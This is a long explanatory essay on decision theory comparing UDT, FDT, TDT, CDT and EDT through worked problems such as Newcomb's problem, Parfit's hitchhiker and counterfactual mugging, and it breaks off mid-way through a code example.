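Dai had assumed that an agent that chose the best output for each input would end up with the best policy, but posted a counterexample in 2010. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose option A or B without communicating with the other. They get $10 each if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

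Under UDT 1.0, the copy with number 1 has to estimate what the other copy will do if S returns A on input 1. If it supposes that the other copy will also choose A, then by symmetry choosing B would mean that the other copy chose B, so both options are worth nothing. If it supposes that the other copy will choose B, then by symmetry choosing B would mean that the other copy chose A, so both options are worth $10. Either way, the agent has to break a tie, for example by taking the option that comes first in the alphabet. But the other copy reasons the same way and breaks the tie the same way, so both choose A and get nothing.

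Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, is for the agent to put its input aside at first and compare whole policies. Here there are four.

| Policy | On input 1 | On input 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

f₃ and f₄ are still tied, but the tie no longer matters. Neither copy uses its number when comparing policies, so both do the same calculation, and any fixed tie-breaking rule gives them the same policy. If the rule selects f₃, each copy then applies f₃ to its own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

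In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

M(f, E) is now the probability of the histories in E if the algorithm implements f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X). It needs to calculate f* only once, since the best policy doesn't depend on the input.

UDT 1.0 doesn't always fail in this problem, because its choice depends on M. Suppose that, according to M, the agent will choose B on input 2 whatever it chooses on input 1, and A on input 1 whatever it chooses on input 2. Then the first copy expects $10 from A and nothing from B, the second expects the reverse, and both get paid. M's estimates are also correct for the case where just one copy chooses differently. But M is supposed to be a general method for estimating consequences, and nothing in the problem favors this pattern over the opposite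 one, with B on input 1 and A on input 2. It is hard to see how such a method could assign certainty to either pattern unless a designer who already knew the right answer had built it in, and a designer who can do that can make the agent choose anything.

UDT 1.0 can also go wrong when there is no tie. In an example from the LessWrong wiki entry *updateless decision theory*, someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Let p be the agent's probability that its counterpart chooses $20, and suppose the agent treats p as independent of its own choice. Asking for $20 is then worth $20 × p, and asking for $10 is worth $10 × (1 − p). A UDT 1.0 agent asks for $10 if p is below one third. Its counterpart reasons the same way, so both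 ask for $10 and each has predicted the other correctly. UDT 1.1 compares the policies directly and always gets $20.

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If we treat the agent's possible selves, one for each input, as players who all want the same thing, then "everyone asks for $10" and "everyone asks for $20" are both Nash equilibria. An agent that adjusts one output at a time can get stuck in the worse one.

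Dai suspected that TDT has the same fault but didn't understand the theory well enough to be sure. The suspicion seems right, because a TDT agent sets the output of its computation *on a particular input*. The numbered copies have different inputs, so neither can set the other's choice. Dai also drew the more general lesson that if reasoning about logical connections doesn't ensure a good outcome even when an agent faces a copy of itself with the same goals, it may well not be enough for agents whose programs and goals differ.

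### The price of comparing whole policies

Four policies are easy to compare, but the number grows extremely fast. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher on the AI Alignment Forum, described the problem in 2024. Suppose an agent acts for n steps, with |O| possible observations at each step and |A| possible actions. There are about |O|^n histories of observations, and a policy assigns an action to every one of them, so there are about

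|A|^(|O|^n)

policies. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 2^10 = 1,024 histories and 2^1024 policies, which is roughly 1.8 × 10^308. An eleventh step would square this number. The agent also has to work out the expected utility of each policy, which may itself take a long time.

Ordinary planning takes much less computation. If the world responds only to what the agent has actually done and not to what it would have done, the agent can start from the last step and work backwards, choosing the best action at each point. In the ten-step example there are 4^10 sequences of actions and observations, or about a million, which a laptop can handle. UDT 1.1 takes more because it allows the world to respond to the entire policy, including the parts the agent never carries out.

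Diffractor argued that a cleverer search wouldn't help much unless we assume more about the world. For any policy, there is a conceivable environment that rewards an agent for following exactly that policy in every circumstance and punishes it for anything else. An agent that has to do well in all such environments can't safely leave any policy out of its search.

Diffractor also questions how updateless such an agent really is. To evaluate a policy, the agent needs to know how likely each observation is after each history if it follows that policy. In the ten-step example, a complete description of one environment contains about 2,000 times as many numbers as there are policies. An ordinary agent would have to learn these probabilities from experience, but a UDT 1.1 agent has them from the start because whoever specified the problem put them in its *prior*, the probabilities it holds before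 any observation. Diffractor thinks people had hidden the difficult part of the theory in this prior.

Diffractor proposes restricting the class of environments. Learning theorists have long known that some classes are too large to learn. For example, learning an arbitrary yes-or-no property of n-bit strings may require seeing nearly every string, but far fewer examples are enough if the property belongs to a suitably small class. Environments that respond to arbitrary policies seem even harder to learn than arbitrary properties. So a workable version of UDT would assume that predictors and other agents behave in some structured way, and would let the agent find out which structure it faces.

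One might object that finding this out is just updating. Diffractor replied that the objection seems strong only because people are vague about what the prior contains. If anyone found a prior that gave a UDT agent good results, it would probably work because it put most of its probability on a restricted class of environments that an agent could learn.

This objection seems to me too quick when applied to UDT 1.1 as a standard, since a theory can correctly describe the best policy without providing a practical way to find it. Exact versions of CDT and EDT also require far too much computation for realistic problems. The objection is more persuasive as an explanation of why there has been so little progress towards an algorithm. Diffractor's ten-part series, which followed from it, looks for a procedure closer to UDT 1.0 that improves a policy by local changes until no such change helps.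 Diffractor reported that this got much further than previous attempts, but the series sets aside coordination between the agent's possible selves, which was the reason for introducing UDT 1.1.

### Three choices that separate the theories

We can classify all the theories by whether the agent chooses an action or a policy, whether it updates on its observations before choosing, and what it supposes when it considers an option. It can suppose that it has learned that it performs the act (a conditional supposition), that something sets the act from outside (causal), or that its decision computation returns a certain output (logical).

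| Theory | Chooses | Updates first? | Type of supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Action | Yes | Conditional |
| CDT | Action | Yes | Causal |
| TDT | Action | Yes | Logical |
| UDT 1.0 | Action | No | Logical |
| UDT 1.1 | Policy | No | Logical |
| FDT | Action or policy | No | Logical |

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other theories in the table, counterfactual mugging separates TDT from UDT 1.0, and the problem of the numbered copies separates UDT 1.0 from UDT 1.1.

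Sources differ on what "logical" means in the last column when applied to UDT. An agent can suppose that its computation returns "one-box" by *conditioning* on this, as EDT does with acts, or by *intervening* on it, as CDT does. TDT uses intervention. UDT's method is less clear, since McAllister's formulas would allow M to work either way. The wiki entry treats UDT 1.0 as EDT with the observations removed from the formula, but *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a post on the same forum, describes a logically causal version of UDT 1.1 as the standard one and distinguishes it from an evidential version.

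### Functional decision theory and Dai's objection to diagrams

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define FDT using a diagram like TDT's. With C(s) for the output of the agent's decision computation on observations s, the expected utility of an option a is

Σ P(o | do(C(s) = a)) × U(o).

The TDT formula also conditions the probabilities on s, alongside the intervention. In FDT, the observations determine only *which node* the agent sets. A different observation changes the evidence a CDT agent conditions on, whereas an FDT agent keeps the same probabilities and intervenes on a different node. This lets FDT use causal-style diagrams without updating, and it corresponds to the role of X in UDT 1.0.

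Yudkowsky and Soares use this formula throughout the paper, but say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy. The two versions give the same answers on every problem in the paper but differ on some problems with several agents. The main formula is therefore closest to UDT 1.0, and the version they prefer is closest to UDT 1.1.

The paper's term for the relation that an FDT agent cares about is *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function depend subjunctively on that function, even if they have never been in contact. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, the writing depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, since buying a green one in Paris would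 not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

To use the formula, an agent needs a diagram showing how a change in one mathematical fact would affect everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a more general operation that would revise the agent's probabilities as if some logical sentence were true. They don't know how to define it, so they give the agent the diagram as an input. Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but they acknowledge that nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence.

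Dai prefers to do without the diagram. According to a remark by Soares quoted in the wiki entry, Dai doesn't endorse FDT's focus on this style of reasoning and hopes that the right suppositions will come from conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution. Soares recalled that this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

On Dai's approach, the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't settled, including statements of the form "source code S returns Y on input X". It then conditions on each statement of that form in turn and compares the results. The agent doesn't need to know which facts depend on which, but it does need sensible probabilities for what would hold if its program returned an output that it doesn't return. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT of this kind but set it aside because nobody had defined conditional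 probabilities for false logical sentences.

The two approaches can also lead to different choices, as TDT and EDT do when a predictor relies on a mere correlation. Consider a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player's program resembles the agent's but is not a copy. If the diagram has no arrow from the agent's computation to the other player's, intervening on the agent's computation does not change the other player's choice, so an agent that intervenes defects. An agent that conditions may still treat its own cooperation as good evidence that the other player will cooperate.

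*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* favors the evidential version of UDT for some problems of this sort. The post also acknowledges a case on the other side, Troll Bridge, which is a logical counterpart of the problems in which a hidden condition causes both a habit and a disease. People usually think the logically causal version gets Troll Bridge right, though the post expresses doubt about what to conclude from it. So the disagreement between CDT and EDT persists when the theories consider computations instead of acts.

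A defender of FDT could weaken Dai's case by showing how to construct the diagram. One recent proposal, in *Operationalizing FDT*, is to count two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share structure. Since people are often confident of things they can't prove, the post suggests extending this to less rigorous arguments. One advantage is that an agent could draw the diagram without pretending to be ignorant of facts it already knew. The post leaves open whether the resulting diagrams would match our intuitions about what depends on what. Sharing structure is also symmetrical, so it can't by itself settle which way an arrow between two related products should point.

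## Testing the theories when nothing is observed before the choice

In some decision problems, the agent has nothing to update on before it chooses. TDT, UDT and FDT then agree, provided that UDT intervenes on the output of the agent's computation instead of conditioning on it, so the same calculation works for all three. CDT and EDT often give different answers, because each theory treats different facts as varying with the choice.

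### The chewing-gum problem

Philosophers often test EDT with the *smoking lesion*, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, tobacco companies promoted a similar story in the 1950s, with a gene instead of a lesion. The companies assumed that people who believed this story would keep smoking. But an EDT agent with the same belief would apparently quit, because smoking would be just as strong a sign of cancer as if it caused the disease.

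Yudkowsky replaces smoking with chewing gum, since readers know that smoking does cause cancer. In his version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses. The death rates are as follows.

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

(Yudkowsky also quotes overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, but no mixture of people with and without the gene could produce those figures.)

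The agent doesn't know whether it has the gene. If g is the probability that it does, its risk of death is 0.08 + 0.81g if it chews and 0.11 + 0.88g if it doesn't. A CDT agent uses the same g for both options, since chewing can't cause it to have the gene. Chewing then lowers the risk by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is between 3 and 10 percentage points, so the agent chews.

An EDT agent uses a higher g for chewing, because chewing is evidence of the gene. Suppose 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene. The risk is then 80.9% given chewing and 19.8% given not chewing, so the agent avoids gum. It would still avoid gum if the correlation were much weaker, as long as more than about 14.6% of chewers had the gene and the figure for non-chewers stayed at 10%.

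A TDT agent chews. In Yudkowsky's diagram, the gene can influence *which* decision computation a person runs, but not what a given computation returns, and the output does not influence who has the gene. If the agent's computation returned "avoid gum", everyone with the gene who ran it would still have the gene and also lose the protection. The probability g is therefore the same for both options, as it is for CDT.

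Nozick discussed cases like this in 1969 and asked one-boxers why they would follow dominance here but not in Newcomb's problem. Many two-boxers think there is no good answer. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Gibbard and Harper the view that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. TDT and FDT agents take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares justify the difference on the grounds that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and acts on the result, whereas a lesion doesn't model anything.

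### Newcomb's Soda

The gum problem differs from Newcomb's problem in its stakes and subject matter, so people might answer the two differently for irrelevant reasons. Yudkowsky designed another case with the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. In a blind trial, a pseudo-random procedure gives half the subjects a soda that makes them want chocolate ice cream and the other half a soda that makes them want vanilla. The desire is entirely subconscious. Each subject then eats one of the two flavors. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who ate each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

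For an EDT agent, the expected payoffs are

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

so the agent eats chocolate. A CDT agent assigns the same probability p to having drunk the chocolate soda whichever flavor it considers. Chocolate is worth p × $1,000,000 and vanilla is worth $1,000 more, so it eats vanilla.

A TDT agent also eats vanilla, although it would take one box from a predictor that simulated it and was right 90% of the time. That predictor's forecast depends on the output of the agent's computation. The soda influences the agent but doesn't depend on that output, because the researchers assigned it without considering how anyone would choose.

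We can check this by asking what would happen if the agent's computation gave a different output to everyone who runs it. If they all switched from vanilla to chocolate, half of them would still have drunk the chocolate soda, and their average winnings would fall from $501,000 to $500,000. In Newcomb's problem, if they all switched from two boxes to one, a predictor that simulated them would fill far more boxes.

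Yudkowsky put both problems, each with 90% accuracy, to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and ate vanilla, as CDT recommends. The other three took one box and settled on vanilla, as TDT recommends. Nozick suggested that people weigh causal and evidential expected utility together, and take one box in Newcomb's problem because the evidential stakes are so large. But in both problems the options differ by $799,000 on the evidential calculation and $1,000 on the causal one, so any fixed weighting that favors one box would also favor chocolate. The three friends' answers therefore count against Nozick's explanation, though four friends of TDT's inventor are very weak evidence about people in general.

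The 90% figure may not apply to the agent, because it describes people whose choices followed their cravings. An agent that acts on its expected utility calculation, whatever it craves, could reasonably think that its choice reveals much less about which soda it drank. The EDT calculation is reliable only if the soda also affects people who choose in this way.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

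In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays once against an exact psychological copy in another room. They reason in the same way and can't communicate. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the payoff table for Newcomb's problem, with the copy's cooperation in place of the full box. Lewis pointed out the equivalence in 1979. A CDT agent treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects for the extra $1,000. The copy does the same, so each gets $1,000.

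An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too, so it values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000. A TDT agent gets the same figures by treating its choice as setting the output that both players share. Both agents therefore cooperate and get $1,000,000. The difference between them starts to matter when the other player is similar but not an exact copy.

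*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an example in which two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. The agent is 80% confident that its partner will make the same choice as it does. By the EDT formula, the expected number of years in prison is

- Confess: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4
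- Stay silent: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4

so an EDT agent stays silent. It would do so whenever it thought a match more than two-thirds likely. A CDT agent confesses at any level of similarity.

A TDT agent needs to know *why* the choices tend to match. We can model this with a gating variable, as with the imperfect predictor. Suppose the partner runs the agent's computation with probability 0.6 and otherwise decides as if by a coin toss. The choices then match 80% of the time, the expected sentences are the ones above, and the agent stays silent. But if the partner merely has a similar temperament and doesn't run a related computation, the agent confesses. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an imperfect model weakens the dependence between two decisions without eliminating it, but the theory has no general way to measure how much remains.

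### Death in Damascus

In the problems so far, a CDT agent could choose without first predicting its own choice. In 1978, Gibbard and Harper gave an example where it can't. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a man meets Death in the market at Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He rides through the night to Aleppo, where he finds Death waiting. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

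To make this a decision problem, suppose that Death has already forecast where the man will be, will go there whatever the man now decides, and is right 99% of the time about either city. The man cares only about surviving. EDT gives him a 1% chance of surviving in either city, and so does TDT if Death forecasts by working through the man's reasoning. Since neither city is better, he should stay in Damascus and save the cost of a horse.

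Under CDT, the man should go to whichever city he thinks he is less likely to choose. Let a be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a), which is also the man's chance of surviving if he stays in Damascus. If a is 0.9, he has an 89.2% chance of surviving in Damascus and a 10.8% chance in Aleppo, so he should stay. But once he plans to stay, a falls. If it falls to 0.1, the two chances swap and he should go to Aleppo.

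### Ratifiability and equilibrium

Richard Jeffrey introduced *ratifiability* to deal with choices that affect their own evaluation. He used it as an addition to EDT, and Paul Weirich and William Harper later adapted it to CDT, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their version, an option is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility on the assumption that the agent takes it. More formally, let

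U(b given a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(b in s),

where the sum runs over states s that the act doesn't influence. Option a is ratifiable if U(a given a) is at least as high as U(b given a) for every alternative b.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under CDT, whichever act the agent expects to perform, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable.

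Suppose the man can also let a coin decide, and Death can't predict how it will land. If he is going to toss the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so every option gives him a 50% chance of surviving. Tossing the coin is therefore ratifiable, but only tied for best. A CDT agent wouldn't pay a penny for the coin, because whatever he believes about where Death is, the CDT formula gives him at least a 50% chance in one of the cities. By the EDT and TDT calculations, the coin raises his chance from 1% to 50% and is worth a great deal. This looks like a serious problem for CDT, since the man can foresee that he will probably die without the coin.

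Even without a coin, deliberation can reach an equilibrium. Suppose the man gradually becomes more confident that he will choose whichever city currently looks better. He ends up with a at 0.5, where the cities look equally good. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce hold that rational deliberation can end in a state like this, with probabilities for the options instead of a decision. The man will still be in one of the cities the next day, and he will wish he were in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius counts this regret against the act and Joyce does not. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

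Such an equilibrium can also cost the agent money. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes three boxes, and the agent may take one. The amount in each box depends on which one a demon predicted the agent would take.

| | Red predicted | Green predicted | Transparent predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

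If all three predictions seem equally likely, red looks best to a CDT agent. But as the agent comes to expect that it will take red, green looks better, and as it comes to expect green, red looks better again. Red and green have the same causal expected value, £110, when the agent is two-thirds confident of taking red and one-third confident of taking green. If the demon is always right, though, agents who choose with these probabilities get £120 two-thirds of the time and £70 otherwise, an average of about £103. An EDT agent takes red and gets £120, and so does a TDT agent if the demon predicts by running its computation.

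J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed comparing *degrees* of ratifiability instead. With two options, a and b, the degree for a is U(a given a) − U(b given a), and the agent chooses the option with the higher degree. In Death in Damascus, suppose surviving is worth 1 and the horse costs a small amount k. The degree is −0.98 + k for staying and −0.98 − k for going, so the man stays, as he would under EDT and TDT. In Newcomb's problem, the degree is $1,000 for two-boxing and −$1,000 for one-boxing, so this version of CDT still recommends two-boxing. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids the option the agent is going to take, even when that option has the best prospects given that the agent will take it. Causal decision theorists haven't agreed on a replacement.

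### The tickle defense

An agent's self-knowledge also helps EDT. According to the *tickle defense*, an EDT agent would chew the gum after all. The gene presumably makes people chew by giving them a desire to chew. An agent can notice whether it has this desire (the "tickle"), and once it knows this, chewing provides no further evidence about the gene.

Suppose an agent notices a craving and becomes 90% confident that it has the gene. Its risk of death is 80.9% if it chews and 90.2% if it doesn't. If it notices no craving and puts the probability at 10%, the risks are 16.1% and 19.8%. It should chew in both cases. The earlier EDT calculation went wrong by comparing a typical chewer, who has the craving, with a typical non-chewer, who doesn't.

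This simple version doesn't work for Newcomb's Soda, where the agent can't detect its craving. Ellery Eells proposed a more general version that relies on a *metatickle*, a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that a common cause can influence a rational agent's act only through these beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows them learns nothing more about the cause from its act. An agent that can't detect a craving directly might also treat its tentative decision as evidence and then reconsider. Yudkowsky objects that this may take several rounds and isn't guaranteed to end.

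### Would it make EDT take both boxes?

The same argument seems to apply to Newcomb's problem. The agent's earlier state of mind led to both the forecast and the choice, so if the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its act provides no further evidence about the forecast. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Eells accepted this conclusion. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists at the time favored two-boxing, so they would have counted this result in the defense's favor.

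It is less clear whether deliberation would lead an EDT agent there. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) reviews a model by Brian Skyrms in which an agent becomes more confident of whichever act currently has the higher evidential expected utility. The *gap* is the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus the probability given two-boxing. One-boxing is better by $1,000,000 × gap − $1,000, so two-boxing is better only when the gap is below 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of either act, because the agent then knows its own inclination.

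An undecided agent in this model has a large gap, so it moves towards one-boxing. When it is almost certain of one-boxing, the gap falls below 0.001 and two-boxing looks better, so it moves back. It gets stuck almost sure of one-boxing but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that starts close to certain of two-boxing ends up certain of it.

Huttegger thinks Skyrms was wrong to tie the closing of the gap to certainty about the act, since an agent can learn all about its own inclinations and still be undecided. In Huttegger's model, the gap closes as deliberation continues, however undecided the agent is. The agent may lean towards one box at first, but the gap eventually falls below 0.001 and stays there. Two-boxing then looks better, so the agent ends up taking both boxes.

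This result assumes that the gap closes, and whether it does depends on how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor only detects people's initial inclinations and is right 99% of the time because 99% of people follow them. An agent that knows its own inclination learns nothing about the box from its act and should take both boxes. But suppose the predictor runs the agent's whole deliberation, including any change of mind. Then an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires still doesn't know everything the predictor knew, because it hasn't yet worked out what they lead to. It is like the observer who knows the full physical state of both calculators but hasn't done the multiplication. The agent's act still gives it evidence about the box, so an EDT agent takes one box.

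Huttegger accepts that the two theories can still conflict, but only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a predictor that knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. That seems a natural reading of Newcomb's problem, so the tickle defense doesn't force a defender of EDT to take both boxes. This reading also answers Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had explained why the defense should apply to the gum but not to the boxes. The defense applies where the agent's self-knowledge screens off the evidence its act would provide, as it plausibly does in the gum problem.

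### How defenders of EDT answer today

Defenders of EDT disagree about the answer. Huttegger develops the tradition of Eells and Jeffrey, which brings EDT closer to CDT and gives up the million. Others, such as Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, still argue for one-boxing. The forum post *Is EDT correct?* asks whether EDT makes any mistakes given the tickle defense, and whether it differs in practice from a "logical" version of CDT. It tries to construct a case in which an unknown mathematical fact affects both the agent's decision and something unrelated, but concludes that the attempt fails. One failed attempt doesn't rule out such a case, and Troll Bridge is still a candidate.

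Ahmed has instead looked for cases in which CDT gives bad advice. Kment discusses one in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or not, and each option is a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that it won't raise its arm.

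| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't influence yesterday's state or the laws of nature, so on the usual understanding of CDT it should raise its arm, which leaves it $9 better off in either column. But if it raises its arm, the proposition is false and it loses $1, whereas if it doesn't, the proposition is true and it wins $1. An EDT agent therefore keeps its arm down. A TDT agent plausibly does too, because what yesterday's state leads to depends partly on the output of the agent's computation.

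Kment agrees with Ahmed about this bet but doesn't adopt EDT in general. Kment thinks agents should use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond their influence determine the act, and CDT on the assumption that such facts don't. Agents should then average the two evaluations, weighted by their confidence in each assumption. This method agrees with CDT on some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others.

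## Testing the theories when the agent observes something first

An EDT agent that could see inside the closed box in Newcomb's problem would take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. UDT agents don't update on what they see, so they often choose differently from both. TDT agents do update, but nobody has defined precisely which observations they should hold fixed while they imagine choosing otherwise, so it is harder to say what they would do.

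### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers a lift to the city. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the lift costs $1,000, which the agent would have to withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is going to pay. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The agent is entirely selfish and nothing else depends on what it does, so gratitude and reputation give it no reason to pay.

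Suppose the agent has reached the city. A CDT agent notes that paying can't cause the driver to have stopped, so paying only costs it $1,000. An EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it is in the city. Given that fact, it is certain that the driver rescued it, whether it supposes that it pays or that it refuses. Both theories therefore compare the same two numbers:

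- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: $0

Both agents refuse to pay. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there 99% of the time.

A UDT agent in the city still uses the probabilities it had before the driver made up their mind:

- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The UDT agent pays the driver, and would pay even if the driver were right only slightly more than half the time. This assumes that the driver's judgment depends on what the agent's computation would return in the city. If the driver judged only by whether the agent's face looked honest, a UDT agent that intervenes on its output would keep the money.

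### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, but Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces it to Gibbard and Harper.

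A CDT agent that sees a full box takes both boxes, as it would if the box were closed. An EDT agent now takes both too, because once it has seen the million, the probability of a full box is 1 whichever act it supposes. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. This result doesn't depend on the tickle defense, because the agent has observed the contents directly.

UDT agents take one box, because they compare policies by what they would bring in before anyone saw the boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and an agent that always takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty, the expected payoffs are

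- One box if full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes if full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

This is the hitchhiker's problem with a different story. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff turns the million into −$1,000, both prizes into $0, and the lone $1,000 into −$1,000,000, which are the hitchhiker's three outcomes. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one story draws attention to a pile of money and the other to death in the desert, and that cheating a rescuer also seems immoral. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

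That seems a good reason to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't settle how to treat them. Someone who is sure that taking both boxes is right could conclude that a selfish agent should also refuse to pay the driver. A two-boxer will also point out that the agent can see the million and gets nothing for leaving $1,000 behind. (A later case called Bomb strengthens this complaint by making the recommended act fatal.) Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes almost never see the million.

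FDT agents also take one box. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to the agents not conditioning on their observations, rather than to how they treat logical links. A CDT agent that chose a decision rule without conditioning on what it saw would take one box too. But an agent that took the full box into account when evaluating rules would still conclude that the rule "take both" brings $1,000 more.

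### Forecasts that the agent could falsify

The wording "on seeing both boxes full" prevents a paradox. Suppose instead that the predictor forecasts the agent's act, and the agent follows the rule "take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full". If the predictor forecasts that the agent will take one box, it fills the second box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts that the agent will take both, it leaves the second box empty and the agent takes one. Every forecast is wrong, so no predictor could be 99% accurate. MacDermott and colleagues mention one author who avoids this by forbidding agents to follow such rules. They prefer to let the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its act. A predictor can always forecast correctly what the agent would do in a particular situation, even if the forecast ensures that the situation doesn't arise.

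Drescher's own version has a different condition. The predictor fills the box only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box whether that box looked full *or* empty. There are four policies:

| If full | If empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $10,990 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |

A UDT 1.1 agent that finds the second box empty therefore leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing, which happens 1% of the time. A UDT 1.0 agent might take the $1,000 instead. If it expects to take both boxes when the second box is full, it does better to take both when the second box is empty too, because changing only one of these responses lowers the payoff from $11,000. It can get stuck taking both boxes in both situations, just as it can get stuck in the game where the agent asks for $10 or $20.

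### Counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits to Vladimir Nesov, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the agent loses the toss, the predictor asks it for $100. If the agent wins, the predictor gives it $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid after losing. The predictor truthfully explains all this and announces that the agent has lost. The two will never meet again, so an agent that pays gets nothing in return, unlike the hitchhiker, whose life was saved.

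Before the toss, with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor is right with probability r about both kinds of agent, the values are

- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × r × $10,000 = 5,000r − 50
- Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − r) × $10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000r

Paying is better when r is above 0.505. The threshold follows the same formula as in Newcomb's problem.

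CDT and EDT agents refuse, because they know that they have lost and that paying will only make them $100 poorer. TDT and UDT agents part company here. With s for the observation "I lost the toss" and C(s) for the agent's output on it, their rules are

- TDT: Σ P(o | s, do(C(s) = a)) × U(o)
- UDT and FDT: Σ P(o | do(C(s) = a)) × U(o)

The TDT rule conditions on s, which removes every outcome in which the agent won the toss. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so a TDT agent refuses. Under the UDT rule, the cases where the agent won keep their probability of one half, and the forecast in those cases depends on the same output. Paying is therefore worth $4,950, so a UDT agent pays.

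Dai used this problem as the first example of UDT. Lightly rewritten, the world program is

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":              # the agent has lost
        if S("heads") == "pay":
            balance = balance - 100
    else:                            # the agent has won
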